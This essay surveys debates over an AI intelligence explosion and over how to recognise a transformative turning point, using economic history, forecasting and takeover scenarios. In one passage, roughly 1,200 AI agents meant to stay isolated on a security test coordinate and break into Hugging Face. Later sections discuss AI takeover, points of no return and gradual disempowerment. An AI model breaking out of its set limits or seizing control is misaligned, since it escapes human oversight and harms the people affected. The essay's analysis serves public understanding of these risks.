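The main objection to an intelligence explosion is that research needs several inputs at once, and the scarcest one limits the rest. Anthropic has already run into a version of this problem because Claude writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has outlined three possible futures. In one, such limits persist and people keep control of the direction, but a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. The others are a stall, which Anthropic considers unlikely, and full recursive self-improvement.

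Cunningham and colleagues give an example of how a bottleneck can cut an acceleration short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half of the computation. If AI improved one of them so much that it needed almost no computation, training would need about half as much in total, but efficiency could then rise no further until someone improved the other process.

Computation for experiments may be the hardest limit to avoid. Epoch AI estimates that about 90 percent of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computation to test ideas. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow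 in proportion to the largest training runs, but they reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and that AI might find better ways to do this. Existing studies do not settle the question.

Data could also run short, since the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by training models through trial and error. This may not work in biology, where feedback comes from slow experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than one across the economy.

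Chan and colleagues cite a model in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the tasks that resist automation. They admit that there are no good data on which tasks these will be.

The objection explains recent evidence well, since AI wrote most of Anthropic's code before research became twice as fast. It is a much weaker guide to how far progress can go, because companies work hardest on whatever is holding them back. If AI learned to review code reliably, for example, the present constraint would disappear and another would replace it.

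### An explosion of many minds

James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, writing in *Science* in 2026, also expect an intelligence explosion. They expect it to come from large numbers of AI systems and people who specialise, argue and check one another's work, as the inhabitants of a city do, rather than from a single machine that rewrites itself. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from connecting minds in new ways, not from better individual brains. They also point to evidence that reasoning models solve hard problems partly by simulating a debate between different points of view.

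This resembles Kremer's theory, in which progress depends on how many people can share ideas. It also fits Chan and colleagues' mechanism better than it may seem, because they expect the equivalent of at least millions of researchers running at once. An explosion can therefore involve many AIs and still be fast, though Evans and his co-authors give no growth equation for estimating its speed.

Groups of AI systems can already cooperate in ways nobody planned. Chan and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a security test, coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

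*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several organisations that share improvements. In this model, the research community as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation is, so measuring each company's feedback loop separately could miss the change.

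## Ways to recognise a transformative turning point in AI

Researchers have proposed very different signs that AI has changed the course of history. Some look for a certain level of ability in AI. Others look for effects on society, a change in how AI is made, or the point after which people can no longer alter the outcome. These signs could appear years apart and in any order.

| Marker | What an observer would see | When anyone could know | How it could mislead |
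|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | a test score or a company's announcement | the same day | the score depends on the set-up and may not carry over to real work |
| Social and economic effect | changes in productivity, jobs and institutions | years or decades later | slow reorganisation can hide a large change |
| Change of mechanism | AI research, or the supply of chips and power, running without people | perhaps within months, mostly inside companies | the transition may be blurred and the evidence private |
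| Point of no return | people losing the ability to change the outcome | perhaps only afterwards | the date depends on who could act, and how |

### A capability threshold

The best-known marker is the arrival of AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that it would not be a turning point. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which made sense as a goal because an explosion leaves no doubt that a bomb works, and because the bomb's use immediately affected the war and relations between states. They expect AGI to bring neither clear proof nor immediate effects, because no level of ability has special significance, and a system above any chosen level would still need useful products, trained workers, new procedures and suitable laws before it changed much.

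Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. The first kind defines AGI by its impact, as OpenAI did in 2018 with "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody can test for this in a laboratory, because it depends on the state of the world as well as on the machine. No AI system, however able, can do a medical researcher's whole job unless people let it run experiments on patients. The second kind concerns what goes on inside a system, such as whether it truly understands, which nobody knows how to observe. The third and most common kind relies on test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise a system as AGI only in retrospect.

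In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on a test in which people can solve every environment. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what information stays available to a model during a long task. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models and did not claim that Astra was AGI. The AI critic Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI.

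Both scores are valid, since one compares models on equal terms and the other shows what a well-equipped system can do. But Astra would have passed a 90 percent threshold in one set-up and missed it by a wide margin in the other. The best score when the test came out in March was about 0.5 percent, so either result is good evidence of rapid progress on this kind of problem, though not enough for an employer or a government to decide what to do next.

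Narayanan and Kapoor also think fears about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is the ability to solve a given task, while power is the ability to change the world, and power depends on what people allow a system to do. For example, proving a theorem is a capability, but a system also needs power to order materials or direct experiments. They argue that people can keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good reasons to do so.

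The distinction is useful, but people do not always decide how much power a system has. OpenAI's agents used their capabilities to get into Hugging Face's computers without anyone's permission.

More capable AI could also have quick effects in hacking. In October 2026 the economist Paul Krugman interviewed the technology writer Azeem Azhar about an attack involving PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites (Krugman 2026, *Azeem Azhar on the Explosion of Hacking and Other AI Issues*). Azhar called the attack a "Wuhan moment". He explained that infectious diseases are always circulating, but one with slightly different characteristics had a far bigger impact. He thought AI models had similarly become good enough to find many software flaws quickly and combine them in new ways. Attackers do not have to retrain a workforce or wait for the law to change, so the case for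 slow effects is much stronger for productivity than for security. Azhar described the attack as one instance of a wider development, and did not think that everything changed with it.

### Social and economic effects

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effects on society are very large, whether or not it resembles a human mind. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Others have used the term for AI that radically changes welfare, wealth or power, or for any AI between a narrow tool and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found these uses too vague and proposed three levels of transformative AI.

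| Level | Effect | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | lasting change in one area, such as warfare or education | nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | lasting change in most important parts of life, with a broad rise in productivity | electricity |
| Radically transformative | the same, but large enough to change the course of measures of human well-being | the agricultural and industrial revolutions |

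At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. The levels differ in how large the change is and how many parts of life it affects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing AI could already reach the first level, for example through mass surveillance. They found no single technology that had reached the third level by itself. AI might still do so, because it is more like a method than a single invention and produces many technologies, including systems for language, vision and robotics.

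However, their definitions refer to AI with the "potential" for such effects, because they accept that nobody can be sure in advance how a system will affect society. The claim that a system is transformative is therefore easy to make and hard to disprove. Actual effects are a firmer test, but they can take a very long time to appear. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also warn that the lower levels might not come first, so observers can't count on a productivity boom to warn them of a larger change.

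In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used the example of electricity to explain why a major technology can leave productivity figures almost unchanged for decades. Thomas Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until around 1920.

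A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling. Belts and pulleys carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners had to place machines where the shaft could reach them, and they often stacked workshops on several floors to keep the shaft short. The system kept turning even if only a few machines had work to do, and friction wasted much of the power. If the shaft broke, everything stopped.

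At first, many factory owners simply replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else. Next, engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor, because wires were easier to route than shafts. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also move one machine or shut it down without disturbing the others.

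Few owners wanted to scrap a working factory to get these benefits, so the new designs appeared first in growing industries that were building new factories anyway. Electricity from central stations also took time to become cheap, and architects and managers had to learn how to use it. In the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's power stations opened, productivity growth in American manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher than in the previous decade. David found that the spread of electric motors could statistically account for roughly half of this rise. An economist in 1900 who looked only at productivity could reasonably have concluded that electricity was a disappointment.

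AI may spread faster. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that it fits into information technology that people already use, and most firms already have computers and internet connections. A rough calculation supports them. If p is the share of users who have adopted a technology, and the odds p/(1 − p) grow at a constant rate r, then going from 10 to 90 percent takes

t = 2 ln 9/r ≈ 4.4/r

Electric motors went from about 5 to 50 percent of factory power in twenty years. On a logistic curve, that is a growth rate (r) of about 0.15 a year, and going from 10 to 90 percent adoption would take about 30 years (t). In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI in production rose from 3.7 to about 9 percent in under two years. At that rate, r is about 0.55 a year and t is about eight years.

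The comparison overstates AI's progress, because a firm counts as a user if it has adopted AI for even a small part of its production. The formula also assumes that nearly everyone eventually adopts. Most importantly, a factory that used a new electric motor to drive its old shafts also counted as electrified, so adoption can come well before the redesign that brings most of the gains.

A stronger reply is that AI could do part of the redesigning. Unlike an electric motor, which could not draw the plans for a new factory, an AI system might write the software a firm needs to use it, train staff and suggest a better way to organise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI agents will simply slot into human jobs. The evidence so far supports them for work that depends on judgement, such as METR's task of designing evaluations. The reply is much more convincing for programming,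 where a computer can check the result.

Employment figures can also mislead because employment may rise for years before machines replace workers. *What times are these?*, by the economic historian Adam Tooze, quotes Niall Ferguson, who cites the historian Matthew Lowenstein's view that industrial technology took centuries to replace horses but powerful AI may replace people in less than a decade. By Ferguson's figures, the number of horses in the United Kingdom grew for most of the age of steam, from about 1.3 million in 1811 to 3.3 million in 1911, and then slumped. Railways carried more goods, and horses hauled them to and from the stations. Rising employment alongside AI would likewise show that people and machines still complement each other, but not that this will last.

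### A change in how AI gets made

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2026 that people should stop using "AGI" as the name of a milestone. She calls it a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. She thinks the term was useful when every AI system was far from matching any of them, but AI abilities are very uneven, so today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. She advises anyone who expects a sudden change to say exactly what would cause it and why.

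She suggests four possible causes. Fully automated AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI could do without people because it would no longer need them to supply energy or chips. If AI became conscious, people should treat it differently. Naming a consequence for each milestone makes these claims much easier to debate than the claim that "AGI" will change everything.

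The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a milestone on the way to automated research, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares the value of AI with that of the engineers. The share of code written by AI is a less reliable sign, because AI can write most of a company's code before research becomes much faster. But no company actually faces this choice, and outsiders would have to trust what a company said it would do. In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the group's forecasts, moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

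Automated research is the marker of a turning point on which opposing sides agree most. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI research can speed up without limit, but they accept that they could be wrong and that early warning systems for recursive self-improvement are important. They add that such self-improvement could happen well before or well after a system meets some definition of AGI. A public warning system would need more of the AI companies' internal evidence than METR could publish in its study of Anthropic.

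Adaptability is harder to measure, since a test of how well a system handles something new stops working once developers have trained systems on similar problems. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* nevertheless treats AI becoming more flexible than people as the critical threshold, and predicts that this will happen within decades. It rates the effect at 10 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale of technological impact. Farming and the Industrial Revolution rank lower, and the only earlier 10 is the rise of the human species.

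Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, has worked out the idea of self-sufficiency in most detail. In an essay for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep running and copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. With today's hardware, it would need robots to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Over time it would also have to replace exhausted materials and invent new technology. The robots would have to be in place already, so ability alone is not enough. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

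Her definition is clear, but nobody will carry out the test. She expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, many robots work, and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace the few people left. Observers could estimate this roughly by listing the jobs in chip-making and power supply that only people can do, and tracking how quickly the list shrinks.

Self-sufficiency would also come too late to be the main warning sign. Cotra notes that AI systems might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work, so safety measures should not wait for a self-sufficient AI population. Her definition is more useful for forecasting, because it reveals disagreements that the term "AGI" hides. Many people who say that AGI already exists would find her ten-year forecast absurd.

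Consciousness, the fourth milestone on Toner's list, has no accepted test. A belief that AI is conscious could become a turning point in how people treat it, even if no one knows whether the belief is true.

### A point of no return

All the markers above concern AI itself or its effects, but Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, asks when people will lose the ability to do anything about the risks. That point of no return could come years before AI systems control any government, and he gives three examples in which there would be no takeover to report. In the first, a very capable AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rival developers are about to release their own. In the second, weaker systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow their development. In the third, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments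 cannot take the danger seriously.

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that the point of no return may well come before economic growth speeds up. AI can't accelerate the world economy until it is cheap enough to do a great many jobs and companies have built factories and tested products. But one very capable system might be enough to gain decisive influence over a government, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. He compares this to European conquest. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still growing at about its old pace.

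Kokotajlo calls these arguments inconclusive and says the historical comparison is far from perfect. Another weakness of the comparison is that world output is an average. English productivity probably began to grow in the 17th century, so someone studying England alone might have seen an economic change before Britain's largest conquests. Spain's conquest of Mexico in 1519–21 fits his argument better. In a forum discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a commenter who appears to be Kokotajlo accepts that the Industrial Revolution supports his argument less than he had thought. In a later review, Kokotajlo stood by the main argument and judged that most of the risk from AI lies in cases where the point of no return comes first.

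The most thorough objection came from a commenter on Kokotajlo's first essay, who compared the problem to stopping a falling ball with a net. A 1-kilogram ball gains 9.8 units of momentum each second. A net that can stop a ball with up to 19.6 units must be used within two seconds, and a net half as strong must be used within one. It therefore makes no sense to ask for "the" point of no return without specifying the net. The commenter also expected influence over AI to fade through many small losses, some of which happened long ago.

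Kokotajlo largely agreed. He replied that he had defined the point relative to a particular group of people and the influence they still have, so earlier losses do not count. His essay had also allowed that control might be lost gradually over several years. A discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* raises another problem with a "soft" version, in which people could still switch AI systems off but no longer have the political will. Political will can return, so it is odd to call its loss irreversible.

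These objections are right, but a practical version of the idea survives them. Suppose that in ten years it will be too late to prevent some harmful outcome. A treaty that takes six years to negotiate must begin by year 4, while an emergency rule that takes one year can wait until year 9. Each response has its own deadline, and the slowest responses have the earliest deadlines. Someone who waits for visible signs of a takeover may have time only for the emergency rule, or may be too late for any response.

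Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control without a decisive event, a sudden jump in AI ability or a plot among AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers, who then spend their wages, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. If AI could do the work more cheaply, competition would push firms to hand over both jobs and decisions, and firms that refused would lose business.

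Losses in one area would then make the others harder to defend. Companies made rich by AI could pay for political influence and persuasive media. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People might stop training for careers they expected AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

Ordinary economic figures might look excellent throughout. Suppose that total output grows by 10 percent a year and people's combined income by 3 percent, starting from a 60 percent share of output. After twenty years their income has risen by 81 percent, but their share has fallen to

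60 × (1.03/1.10)²⁰ ≈ 16 percent

The share never falls by more than four percentage points in a year, and people are richer every year. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing either outcome.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, interpret it, organise and fight back. He therefore thinks societies are unlikely to slide smoothly into catastrophe, and expects conflict, reversals and differences between countries.

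This criticism is persuasive against a forecast, because any account of twenty years without a strike, a boycott or an election upset is missing something. It is less effective against the possibility itself. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and their main claim is that it would lose its force. English labourers after the Black Death could defy a legal limit on their wages because landowners needed workers. Workers whom nobody needed could still protest, but a strike would not hurt their employers. Their votes would have more effect than a strike, provided that elections still decided who governed.

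Even while growth, profits and average income looked healthy, observers could detect a gradual loss of human control by measuring labour's share of income, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the number of important decisions that firms leave to AI. They could not tell from these measures exactly when the loss had become irreversible.

### Historical comparisons as evidence

Most arguments about these markers rely on history, including the comparisons with electricity and European conquest. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that those who expect AGI to transform society ("transformationalists") and those who doubt it ("sceptics") are divided more deeply by assumptions about history than by technical questions. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely. Weak sceptics dispute particular forecasts,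 while strong ones doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over long periods. In Fisher and Severini's account, the underlying disagreements are about whether a machine can be intelligent at all, how far ahead people can predict, and what shape technical progress takes.

Forecasters who expect progress to keep accelerating and those who expect it to level off have both trusted curves too much. In the early 1900s the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output to predict that the rate of progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025 or before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that new ones take over so regularly that overall progress stays exponential. His leading critic, Theodore Modis, thinks that growth under competition always follows an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. In 2005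 Modis fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent.

Early data can rarely settle such an argument. On the standard S-curve, growth proceeds at a rate of

r·(1 − y/K)

where y is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the rate that an exponential would keep. When y has reached 5 percent of the ceiling, growth is only 5 percent slower than on the exponential curve, a difference that would be easy to miss in real data. People who disagree about whether a ceiling exists can therefore fit the same points equally well.

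Fisher and Severini think that strong transformationalists have the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that change is certain. Fisher and Severini also warn that believing change is inevitable encourages a race to be first, which can help bring it about. But they go too far in saying that none of the three questions is open to scientific proof. The question about the shape of progress includes whether AI is speeding up AI research, and companies have since begun to measure that, though roughly.

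In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) makes a different complaint, that historical comparisons comfort people. The Allies defeated fascism, and the nuclear powers managed their arms race, so a comparison with either implies that things will turn out well this time too. People who invoke the Manhattan Project talk less about Hiroshima. He thinks this leads them to underestimate both the danger and how new the situation is.

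He also rejects the Manhattan Project as a model for AI because private fortunes, debt and financial engineering drive the present race. He cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) had noted that export controls restrict the missiles and aircraft needed to deliver nuclear weapons, while little can stop an AI model from spreading once a developer openly releases it. Users can also cheaply remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

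Tooze is right that people choose comparisons whose endings they can bear. The plague and the outbreak of war in 1914 are less comforting. But calling a situation unprecedented also requires a comparison, as his own contrast with the 1940s shows. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly reject the bomb as a model for AI, but expect AI to take decades to spread because electricity, computing and the internet did. Comparing AI with the bomb or with electricity is weak evidence if it only assumes that AI will turn out the same way. Electricity is better evidence once we know why it spread slowly, because we can then ask whether firms using AI will have to rebuild as much as factories did.

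### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments and companies may have to act before any of these markers is certain. One response is to decide in advance on thresholds and what should happen when AI reaches them. If people choose a threshold after seeing the result, those with a stake can pick one that suits them. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare that they have built AGI, since doing so could support their valuations and attract customers and staff. A company facing strict rules for dangerous systems would have the opposite incentive. To be useful, a threshold must specify the test, the set-up, the score, who does the measuring and what follows. Astra's two scores show how much the set-up can matter.

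Setting a threshold does not guarantee that anyone will keep to it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have used talk of an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence to discard existing safety thresholds. Independent evaluators and legal force would make thresholds harder to discard, but even a legal threshold can become outdated if developers train their systems to do well on the chosen test.

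Several indicators together give better evidence of a turning point than one, provided that they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a turning point is under way, and that each indicator would appear 80 percent of the time if it were and 20 percent of the time if it were not. One positive indicator raises the probability to 31 percent, and three independent ones raise it to 88 percent. If all three are tests made up of mathematics and programming problems, they may be little better than one, in which case the probability stays close to 31 percent. A test score, a measured change in the pace of research and a fall in labour's share of income would be more convincing together, because they are different kinds of evidence.

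How sure one has to be before acting depends on what each mistake would cost. Let a be the cost of acting when there was no turning point, and b the cost of failing to act when there was one. If acting in time avoids b completely, it is worth acting once the probability exceeds

a/(a + b)

If acting too late is as bad as acting needlessly, action is justified once the probability of a turning point exceeds 50 percent. If acting too late is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

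People disagree sharply about how much harm would come from acting too early or too late. Acting too early could delay medical and economic benefits, entrench the wrong rules and make later warnings less believable. Narayanan and Kapoor think some proposed policies based on comparing AGI with nuclear weapons would probably be disastrous. Acting too late could be much worse if the result is permanent, as Kokotajlo fears. A halt may also become more damaging over time as more of the economy depends on AI investment, so a government that waits for better evidence can become less willing to act on it.

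Delays in measurement make waiting even riskier. Epoch AI needed about 20 months of data after April 2024 to detect the break it found in that month. If a government had then taken two years to pass a law and bring it into force, the response would have come about 44 months after the change. This is a reason to take low-burden, reversible steps on weak evidence, such as requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does or giving outside evaluators access to internal models. A long halt in development should require much stronger evidence, but governments could shorten the delay by drafting the rules for one in advance.

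Warnings can also change what they warn about. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. Jedlička expects something similar with AI. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in society that people cause by expecting AI to reach a technological threshold, whether or not it ever does. Rival states might rush to reach the threshold first, workers might strike, and investors might pour money in or pull it out. Historians could then date the upheaval clearly but find no matching change in what AI could do.
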